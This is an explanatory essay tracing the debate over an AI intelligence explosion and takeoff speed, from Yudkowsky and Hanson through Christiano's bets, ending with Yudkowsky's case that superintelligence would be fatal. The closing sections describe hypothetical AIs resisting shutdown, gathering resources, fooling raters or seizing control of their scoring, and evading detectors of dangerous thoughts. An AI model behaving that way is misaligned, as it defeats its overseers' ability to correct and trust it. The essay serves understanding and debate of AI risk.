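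A limit helps only if it is low. If the AI could never exceed 1,000 times its starting level, the curve for a = 1.5 would still reach that limit at t = 1.94. Yudkowsky thinks the limits are far above the human brain. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation in the brain gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires. He estimates that a mind could run a million times faster than ours and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

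Growth can also leave such a curve long before the laws of physics limit it. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. The hard part is predicting how far AI would follow the curve before leaving it.

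### What the growth of human brains shows

To estimate the returns, Yudkowsky collected cases in which someone or something had invested in better thinking. Some showed exponential growth and others linear growth. He warned against picking a favourite case and assuming AI would behave the same way. He wanted a single causal model that fitted all of them.

His main evidence came from hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same thinking with 19 percent instead of 20. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection should then favour a smaller brain, freeing energy for something else, such as the immune system. But hominid brains grew, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's by the figure he used in 2013. Yudkowsky concluded that better mental algorithms had made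 a bigger brain more worthwhile, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

The mathematics of evolution supports part of this. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has about a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 768 generations. With a 0.3 percent advantage, it would be a tenth as likely to spread and take ten times as long. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen steeply, the evolution of intelligence would have almost stalled, and the fossil record shows no sign of that.

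The best rival explanation is that natural selection rewards having offspring, not research ability. People compete mostly with other people, so being slightly cleverer than a rival may bring a large reproductive advantage even if it adds little to the ability to solve hard problems. Yudkowsky conceded that competition for mates could have had this effect. He also noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and concluded that recent selection for larger brains had not been strong.

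Even on Yudkowsky's own reading, the evidence only just reaches the threshold. He thought steady selection had produced linear or slightly faster than linear gains in intelligence. If the gains were linear and an AI replaced natural selection with effort proportional to its own ability, a would be exactly 1. Faster than linear gains would put it above 1. But as he pointed out, selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, and that alone could explain why the gains seemed to speed up.

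### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

In their 2011 debate, Yudkowsky attributed the gap between chimpanzees and humans to brain design, while Hanson attributed it to culture. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky still saw the gap as a sign that further changes to a brain could bring enormous gains.

He also gave the strongest argument against this reading. Humans are much more numerous than chimpanzees, and perhaps most of the gap comes from acquiring language, which can happen only once. Going from sharing no knowledge to sharing 1 percent of it might matter far more than going from 1 percent to 99 percent. If so, an AI with a better brain would gain much less over humans than humans gained over chimpanzees.

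Yudkowsky replied that such a young species is unlikely to be 99 percent of the way past the threshold rather than 10 percent or 0.03 percent. People still have to teach every child from scratch, whereas AIs could copy complete skills to one another. He also asked why the printing press had brought such large gains if speech and writing had already captured most of the benefit. These are good reasons to expect more gains from sharing knowledge, but they do not show that the gains would continue, because perfect copying would also be a one-time gain.

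### Moore's law with faster researchers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky returned to his 1996 calculation, in which researchers who run on the computers they design reach infinite speed in a finite time. This calculation corresponds to a = 2 in the model above. He had long since stopped treating it as a forecast, but he still thought that faster engineers would outpace Moore's law.

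He supported this with an argument from economics. In 1976, Robert Lucas pointed out that a trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. A pattern that depends on people's behaviour may not hold when that behaviour changes. Moore's law depends on how fast engineers think, so it should not hold if their speed changes. It would stay on schedule only if chips became harder to improve at exactly the rate the engineers sped up, and nobody has given a reason to expect that.

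The strongest competing explanation is that effort and production drove the trend more than clever ideas did. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* links the trend to the experience curve, the tendency of costs to fall as an industry's total output rises. On this account, costs fall exponentially only while production grows exponentially, and faster thinking alone is not enough to build factories. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expected an AI to first improve its software and take over existing computers, because new chip factories take so long to build.

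Experiments could also hold up fast thinkers. Yudkowsky observed that astronomers and particle physicists use every minute on their instruments, but most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep. He inferred that thinking is the bottleneck in most research. That is true at human speed, but researchers who thought a thousand times faster would soon be waiting for their equipment in most other fields too.

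### Chess programs

Chess ratings have risen only linearly, which seems to support the view that self-improvement fizzles out. Yudkowsky accepted this but pointed to the gains from better software. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had an Elo rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 on a computer with about a fifth of that power. A lead of 500 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 95 percent.

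This shows that a machine can get much better without more hardware, but human programmers found the improvements. A chess program cannot use its skill to write better chess programs. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes chess programs as a prime example of narrow AI, since they cannot apply their skill to unrelated problems.

Yudkowsky also argued that human groups are inefficient, citing a 1999 chess match in which Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Yudkowsky took this to mean that one good brain can outdo thousands that communicate only by speech and writing. He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the evidence substantially.

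### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, rejected the whole idea in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". He argued that a mind works only together with a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone would soon stop helping. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human intelligence. He also argued that if the brain mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they generally don't.

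Chollet also denied that any individual mind can design a mind better than itself. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that of the billions of human brains so far, "none has done so". He thought civilisation as a whole might build superhuman AI, but he expected such an AI to be one more contributor to it, no more able than a person to design a better mind alone.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay point by point. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule due to Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is about 67 percent. A rule that always puts the chance at 73 percent does slightly better on a coin with exactly that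 bias, but worse on most others. If all sequences of flips were equally likely, neither rule would beat guessing. But the real world has patterns, as real coins do, so some methods work across far more situations than others, just as humans can work in places where octopuses can't, such as the Moon.

On IQ, he repeated that people differ very little on the full scale of intelligence. The limits of the cleverest people are therefore weak evidence of what a mind with a much larger or faster brain could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's inability to build a rocket was weak evidence of what humans could do. He answered the claim that only a civilisation can make such advances with the example of AlphaGo Zero. Its success refutes any general rule that one machine cannot outdo the combined work of humanity, though Go is an easier case than research.

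Chollet held that self-improving systems are already all around us and progress roughly linearly, because some part always holds back the rest. His best argument was that science has many more workers than it had a century ago, yet in his judgement physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. In his reply, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially. That counts against Chollet's general claim of linear progress, but exponential growth corresponds only to a = 1, and the economy needed exponentially growing inputs to achieve it.

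Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science. He blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single AI to have the same problem. In the 2013 paper he had gone further, calling himself a cynic about how much extra scientists add, though he admitted that the sociology of science was not really his field. His explanation may be right, but he offered no measurement to distinguish it from the simpler explanation that discoveries get harder to make.

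He also doubted that bottlenecks would cancel out the benefit of faster minds. He guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had to wait for their experiments, progress might speed up only 50-fold, which would still fit fifty years of research into one. Chollet's argument gives good reason to expect such losses but does not show that they would cancel the whole speedup.

### Thorstad: good ideas get harder to find

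David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, put the case for diminishing returns more precisely. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest take longer and longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Moore's law continued between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort, and by 2014 doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research as in 1971.

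These figures count against a well-known version of the explosion argument. Bostrom had modelled an AI's rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, a is 1. Bostrom suggested that difficulty might fall as intelligence rose, which would make a equal 2, and supported this by supposing that a roughly constant effort had kept Moore's law going. Thorstad points out that this effort was far from constant.

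One reply is that AI researchers would be better than human ones. Thorstad grants that they could cope more easily with a growing body of knowledge, but argues that good ideas would still become harder to find, whoever is looking. That is true, but research can get harder during an explosion, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

By Thorstad's own figure, the research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. There were about 21 doublings in that time, so each took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If AI does the research and runs on those chips, growth runs away when each doubling raises research output by more than 14 percent, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. If output rises by less than 14 percent, the doublings come further and further apart. Twice as many chips can run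 twice as many AI researchers, who could well produce 14 percent more. An 18-fold fall in research productivity is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion.

This calculation covers only research, and Thorstad's other objections are strongest on what it leaves out. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories could easily make up that tenth. Thorstad also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. If research ability grows that slowly, more chips will mean many more AI researchers of about the same quality, and Yudkowsky himself thought adding researchers was the least effective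 way to speed up science.

Thorstad concludes that people should put little confidence in an explosion until its defenders provide much stronger evidence. He is disputing the claim that growth will continue until AI exceeds humans by orders of magnitude. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, so his argument is weaker against a short burst of progress, which could still leave people little time to react. Measurements of AI research itself came later, and they bear on this dispute more directly than data on drugs or transistors.

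### What Yudkowsky could not settle

The 2013 paper contains no estimate of the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Yudkowsky proposed that researchers write down each side's assumptions as growth curves, rule out the curves that conflict with history, and work out what the remaining curves imply. He thought this might take a doctoral thesis or a funded team. He expected the result to favour an explosion, and admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model indicated that there would be no explosion, he probably could not help expecting to find a mistake in it.

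Yudkowsky did not think anyone could predict when an explosion would happen, writing "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He was also unsure how capable an AI had to be to start one. Natural selection, which involves no understanding, had produced humans, so an AI worse than human programmers might start an explosion by trying many more changes. His best guess for the threshold was somewhere between an improved optimising compiler and a very fast von Neumann that could work on many problems at once.

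Another open question was how fast AI would be improving when it reached human level. Its progress might be speeding up, or it might have already used up the easy improvements, which would give people more time to respond. Yudkowsky still expected one project to pull ahead of the rest, but he had moved some way towards Hanson's view that many projects might advance together, because open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing their improvements.

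Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than extra hardware, and thought it pointless to use the growth of computing power to predict when AI would arrive. But he did not rule out that someone might set off an intelligence explosion by running a promising design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He saw almost no way to estimate how likely that was.

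## 2017 to 2025: what deep learning did to the forecast

In the twelve years after Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, developers made much of their progress by training fairly simple neural networks on far more data with far more compute. They also found better algorithms, but nobody built a seed AI that became generally intelligent by rewriting its own code.

A trained network is badly suited to that kind of rewriting. The program that runs it is short, and nearly all its ability lies in billions of parameters that nobody can read or edit like ordinary code. To get a better model, developers change the training method or the data, test the change in small experiments, and then pay for a new training run. Recursive self-improvement now means AI doing this work in place of human researchers.

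The deep learning route makes each generation of AI slower to develop, because experiments and training runs for a frontier model take weeks or months. It also requires chips and electricity, which an AI cannot produce by thinking. But it removes a step that Yudkowsky had thought necessary. He later wrote that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little design general systems needed. He could now imagine developers scaling a system somewhat past human level without self-improvement, and he found it more plausible that AI might stay near that level for a while.

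### AlphaGo Zero

The first big surprise came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Go program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. During the match, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that truly superhuman play might look to human experts like an even game until the machine won. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that this at least partly invalidated the post.

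AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. A single network estimated which moves were promising and who was winning. The program used these estimates to search ahead, and the search usually found better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. The improved network made the next search better, and after three days the program was superhuman. This was a powerful feedback loop, but it was not recursive self-improvement, because the program never changed its own training method.

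Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program was evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than design, but DeepMind produced a stronger player after discarding centuries of human Go knowledge. He had also expected developers to depend on one another's components, but one laboratory pulled ahead with a simple system. Go programs had gone from having no real chance against professionals to being far better than them in about two years, without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

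Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world at tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and doubted that it was anywhere near the last one needed. He had responded similarly to the original AlphaGo in *How Different AGI Software*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, writing that big jumps in innovation are rare and that most value comes from many small ones. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of large single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his mind.

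Hanson was right that Go alone could not settle how broad an AI system's abilities could be. Language models are a better test, because one network can translate, write code and answer questions about law. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. They used a simple, standard design and a lot of compute, and beat many specialised programs.

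That breadth counts against Hanson's expectation that general ability would need a complicated set of parts. But language models learn from trillions of words of human writing, so they depend on accumulated knowledge far more than AlphaGo Zero did. And no single small project has left the others behind. The leading models come from several large companies that copy one another's methods and release similar systems within months of each other, much as Hanson expected.

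### The argument that human level is no ceiling

In *The Problem*, MIRI uses cases like Go to argue that AI will not stop at human level. Once people have automated a mental task, computers have usually come to do it far faster and better than anyone. Human brains are also unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence. People are poor at mental arithmetic, evolution did not select them for scientific ability, and evolution has tried only a small part of the range of possible minds. Engineers can also redesign and update digital systems, even after deployment. MIRI therefore expects strong AIs to be far outside the human range.

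This is a strong case against a ceiling, but a weaker one for the separate claim that AI will pass through the human range quickly. In the version it posted on the LessWrong forum, MIRI says that in board games and protein structure prediction AIs spent "little or no time" at the level of top professionals. The time looks much longer when measured from ordinary competence. Chess programs could compete with human players in the mid-1960s, but took about forty years to become far better than all of them. Go programs took about eight years to cover a similar distance. Language models have written passable essays and code since about 2020, and in 2025 their work was still comparable to people's.

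The difference matters for safety because, if AIs about as good as human researchers exist for several years before superintelligence, people can study how they go wrong and use them for alignment research. Critics of *The Problem* objected that it leaves out this possibility. One defender conceded that part of its wording was hyperbolic, but maintained that people badly underestimate how far it is possible to surpass human ability.

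### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, took over from Hanson as the main defender of a gradual takeoff. He was less certain of it than Hanson and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody usually builds it first. He therefore expected a very powerful AI to transform the economy before anyone had an incredibly powerful one. Investors would also have a reason to pay for the weaker AI. If it is worth spending a certain sum to build an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth spending half that sum six months earlier to build one that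 could earn enormous profits.

He called a takeoff slow if world output, the total value of everything the world produces, doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, since 1.19⁴ is about 2. At today's rate of about 3 percent, doubling takes more than twenty years.

A "slow" takeoff would therefore be very fast by ordinary standards. Suppose successive doublings take eight, four, two and one years. This counts as slow, but output grows sixteenfold in fifteen years, and only about two years separate the end of the four-year doubling from the start of the one-year doubling. If the pattern continued, each doubling would take half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation. Christiano accepted that growth could accelerate this way. He claimed that people would see the acceleration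 coming in the economy, but he did not think that would make it safe. In 2026 he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years.

### Smooth trends against sudden thresholds

Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay in September 2021, and the two then argued about it directly. In Yudkowsky's main forecast, the economy keeps growing at about its usual rate until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He thought regulation would keep most of the benefits of earlier AIs out of the economy. For example, researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay comes afterwards. Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and that it was unlikely every government in the world would block this.

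Their deeper disagreement was about thresholds. Yudkowsky said that a machine with 95 percent of the necessary technology may have almost none of the effect. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly at even a fifth of the speed of the one that worked. He expected AI self-improvement to follow the same pattern, and guessed that AI might go from mediocre to great at it in only a month, or even an hour.

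Christiano thought the chimpanzee comparison was misleading because evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI developers will exploit any partial form of general intelligence as soon as they can build it. He also argued that before any system could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, a system built years earlier would already have undergone one in a month. He expected AI's contribution to research to grow until it matched that of humans, after which it might double in roughly a year rather than in weeks. AlphaGo did not worry him, because its jump in ability came when a large laboratory entered a field that had seen little investment. An industry that had already spent trillions of dollars would have fewer easy gains left.

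The arithmetic of chain reactions gives Christiano some support. Crossing a multiplication factor of 1 produces a sudden explosion only if the generations are very short, as in Fermi's reactor, or the factor keeps rising quickly. This limits the force of Yudkowsky's point that a factor of 0.999 leads to a completely different outcome from one of 1.001. Christiano's argument is weak in a different place, because it requires developers to build and use the intermediate systems. He agreed that takeoff could be sudden if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

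Events up to 2025 fit parts of both forecasts. Yudkowsky had doubted that AI would remain for long general enough to be very valuable but not general enough to be world-ending. People have used such systems widely for several years, which favours Christiano. By 2025 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, largely for AI. That is closer to the huge, crowded industry Christiano expected, though he had guessed that annual investment would eventually reach trillions.

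Christiano was wrong about other things. He expected Nvidia to lose its large profit margins on AI chips, but the margins grew. He also guessed that coding assistants might start below $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually. Four doublings would bring that to less than $160 million, but coding assistants were earning far more by 2025.

World output has not sped up noticeably. Christiano's four-year doubling has not begun, and Yudkowsky expects output to look normal until the end, so both would predict ordinary growth in the early stages. Only something close to the takeoff can settle their main disagreement.

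### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming events had proved him right without having said beforehand what he expected. They looked for something to bet on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems.

Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gives the terms of a bet on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Math Olympiad could win a gold medal under contest conditions such as the time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at "at least 16%", which they later treated as exactly 16. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of an AI having the ability by the end of 2025, but Christiano said in a comment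 on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

They had agreed to score the bet in bits, where one bit means the evidence is twice as likely on one view as on the other. Yudkowsky had given the result twice Christiano's probability, so he gained one bit. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, on this evidence alone. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent.

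The result may be worth less than one bit of evidence. Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought gold unlikely, and neither had studied the question for long. Christiano had written beforehand that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. He nevertheless said that a gold would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to as much as 50 percent, or somewhat less if the AI failed on the hardest problems, which it did.

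The 2025 problems were also a poor test. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was one of the three hardest since 2000. The main advance was in reliability, since the models produced five complete proofs without a logical gap. Google's systems had solved four of six problems in 2024, and one of its models had solved a fairly hard problem from the American olympiad in May 2025. Christiano lost the bet, but progress toward gold looked more like the steady improvement he expected than a sudden jump.

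Olympiad problems also take much less time than mathematical research. Contestants average an hour and a half per problem, as a comment on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) pointed out days after the medals, while good research takes months or years.

### Why Yudkowsky distrusts dates and warning signs

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that people who wait for a clear sign that AGI is near will wait too long. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room while students answered a questionnaire. Students sitting alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time. With two actors in the room who ignored it, the figure fell to 10 percent. On his account, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it helps because it lets everyone know at once that they can leave without looking foolish. He expected plenty of evidence that AGI was near, but no signal that would serve the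 same purpose as the alarm. He wrote that the choice was to "act despite that, or not act", a line reprinted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

He added that experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Fermi was 90 percent sure in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Most members of a panel of leading AI researchers once agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two years, and after a silence he got two hesitant answers.

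Such opinions can vary greatly with the wording of a survey question. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at all work. The combined forecast gave an even chance within 121 years when the question was about every occupation, but within 44 years when it was about every task.

As Yudkowsky acknowledged, none of this shows that AGI is close, since experts also said "fifty years" about technology that really was fifty years away. His prediction about alarms has only partly held up. In 2023, some of the most cited AI scientists signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction, which made the worry much more respectable but did not produce agreement on how near the danger was. On Christiano's view, a doubling of the world economy would be a clearer warning, if it came first.

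Yudkowsky's second argument was against dating AGI by comparing computers with brains. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines a conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would match it around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

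In Yudkowsky's account, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good forecast only for the first. If computing power doubled every two years and builders in 2010 needed a thousand times the brain's computing power to make up for their ignorance, his date would be twenty years too early. It would be twenty years too late if they knew enough to need only a thousandth of the brain's computing power.

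A 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the brain and other biological comparisons to estimate the compute needed for AI that would transform the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives its results as a 10 percent chance of such AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected the report's method and thought the dates were too late.

Yudkowsky seems to have been right that Cotra's report put AGI too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But the same review credits Cotra with foreseeing that more compute would drive the AI boom. In 2013, Yudkowsky had thought it pointless to forecast AI from the growth of computing power, so her report was a better guide to how progress would happen.

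### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Critics usually start with his early forecasts. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post on deference, in 1999 he expected nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, to arrive no later than 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both forecasts failed. He made them when he was about twenty and still hoped to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible, so they are weak evidence about his later arguments. They are better evidence that he could be very confident and badly wrong about timing, which fits his later view that almost nobody can forecast timing.

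His account of how AI would arrive was also wrong in important ways. He expected people to write it by hand and understand each part. He expected much of the progress toward very capable systems to come from self-improvement, and he gave too little weight to compute. He also thought one project might pull far ahead of the rest, and by 2025 none had.

Two of his other expectations held up well: that simple, general methods could beat large stores of hand-built knowledge, and that success in one area could carry over to many others. He often says that, on a scale from Hanson's position to his own, events have gone further in his direction than he predicted. That favours him over Hanson, but it is also a forecasting error, as he told Christiano. The scale leaves out developments that neither man predicted, such as a general system that gets much of its ability from training on human writing.

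The evidence is mixed for his claim that the range from village idiot to Einstein is tiny. In 2021 the best language models still got many primary-school word problems wrong, and four years later they were winning Olympiad gold. That is very fast by the standards of education or evolution, but much slower than AlphaGo Zero's three days, and slow enough for people to notice what is happening.

The forecasts that matter most to his case are still unresolved. He once gave Caplan even odds, not entirely seriously, that AI would end the world by 2030. Up to 2025, people still directed the research behind each new generation of models, so there was no example of AI taking over that work and speeding up with each round. Nobody has built a superintelligence either, so nobody has seen how quickly one would follow human-level AI or what it would do to the people who made it.

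## 2022 to 2025: why Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to be fatal

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky argues from how training works and from what any capable system with a goal would have reason to do. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. His 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the case partly through parables and a long story about an AI named Sable.

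His standard for success is low. In the copy of the essay on MIRI's website, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that had a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turned out to work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But no such textbook exists, and he expects the first serious mistake to kill everyone, so no one could learn from it.

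Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot write a goal into a trained network, and that rewarding good behaviour does not determine which goal produces that behaviour. He also argues that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. He concludes that the first AI that could defeat humanity must already be aligned, because people will not get another chance to align it.

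### Nobody writes the goal

Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" to describe behaviour, not feelings. The chess program Stockfish guards its queen, sets traps and changes its plans when an opponent blocks them, so they say it wants to win. MIRI expects any superintelligence to have wants in this sense, because finishing a long task in an unpredictable world means getting past many obstacles. A system that stopped at the first obstacle could not run a large engineering project, and companies are trying to build systems that can.

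Developers do not specify a language model's goal the way programmers of the chess engine Stockfish specified what counts as winning, and they cannot look one up in the parameters that training produces. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares reading a model's parameters to predicting a person's behavior from their DNA, and adds that engineers know even less about parameters than biologists know about genes.

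Interpretability researchers are learning to read the internals of neural networks. Neel Nanda, who leads this work at Google DeepMind, said in 2024 that it was "absolutely ridiculous" to conclude from their progress that they had the problem under control. Yudkowsky also argues that if developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector for dangerous thoughts, they reward dangerous thoughts that the detector misses as well as safe ones. In his view, even a perfect detector would only reveal that a model was dangerous, not how to build a safe one.

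In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier doubts that the way developers grow AI supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, because he had already reached it in 2006, when he expected people to write AI by hand. She also thinks growing AI may make it safer, because today's models learn from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking.

Her first point is not decisive, because the two methods can fail for different reasons. Programmers who write a goal by hand may choose a bad one, while developers who train a network may choose a good goal and get a network with a different one. MIRI calls these failures of outer and inner alignment. Her point about human writing is stronger. A model trained on most of what people have published contains detailed information about what they value, which Yudkowsky's seed AI would have had to learn some other way. But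 a model, like a skilled con artist, can use accurate information about people's values without sharing those values.

### Evolution and the taste for ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that training can produce the wrong goal comes from human evolution. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, but it gave people more immediate desires, including a taste for sweet and fatty food, rather than a desire for as many descendants as possible. When such food was scarce, people who sought it out ate better and left more descendants.

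Then people became much better at getting what they wanted. They invented ice cream, which satisfies the taste without benefiting health, and contraceptives, which allow sex without reproduction. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described this as a small difference in the training environment that became a big one after a technological upgrade. People had farmed for thousands of years before modern contraception, so a long record of behaviour that suited natural selection would have been a poor guide to what came next.

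The same thing could happen to an AI. Suppose human raters score a model's answers to a million questions. The model might acquire the goal of helping people or the goal of getting high scores. Where the raters judge correctly, both goals lead to the same answers and the same scores, so which one the model acquires depends on which is easier for training to find. Where the raters make mistakes, the goal of getting high scores does better, and training favours it. If the model later becomes able to fool the raters whenever it likes, or to take control of the scoring, the two goals lead to completely different behaviour.

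Yudkowsky thinks this problem does not arise when training an AI's abilities. If a model misunderstands the world, it makes wrong predictions, which training corrects, but a model with the wrong goal may give the right answer every time, so there is no error to correct. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject the comparison between training and evolution in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, which they think makes it more like a child's learning than like evolution. Children raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral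 to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably think so too.

This difference is real, but it does not remove the problem of the two goals. Training can adjust every parameter, but it does so according to how the model behaves, and the two goals produce the same behaviour on most of the questions. Children also inherit social instincts that help them absorb the values around them, and a network starts without those instincts.

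A better objection is that developers can look for cases where an AI's goals differ from the intended ones. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress and add clever test cases. The philosopher Will MacAskill also objects that evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would keep maximising their number of descendants in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will try to build AIs that keep pursuing the intended goals in such environments.

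Christiano has suggested comparing training to selective breeding instead. He thought that breeding humans for friendliness might well keep working until their descendants were far more capable than anyone alive now, if the smartest of the friendly ones ran the process carefully. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agrees that careful training could make a model's behaviour somewhat more robust in new situations, but he doubts that the company that builds the first AGI will be careful enough.

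Human evolution therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen, but gives little idea of how likely it is when engineers know about it and are trying to prevent it.

### Whether present models are evidence

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares make no predictions that anyone can test before it is too late. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make systems as capable as today's language models behave in a friendly way.

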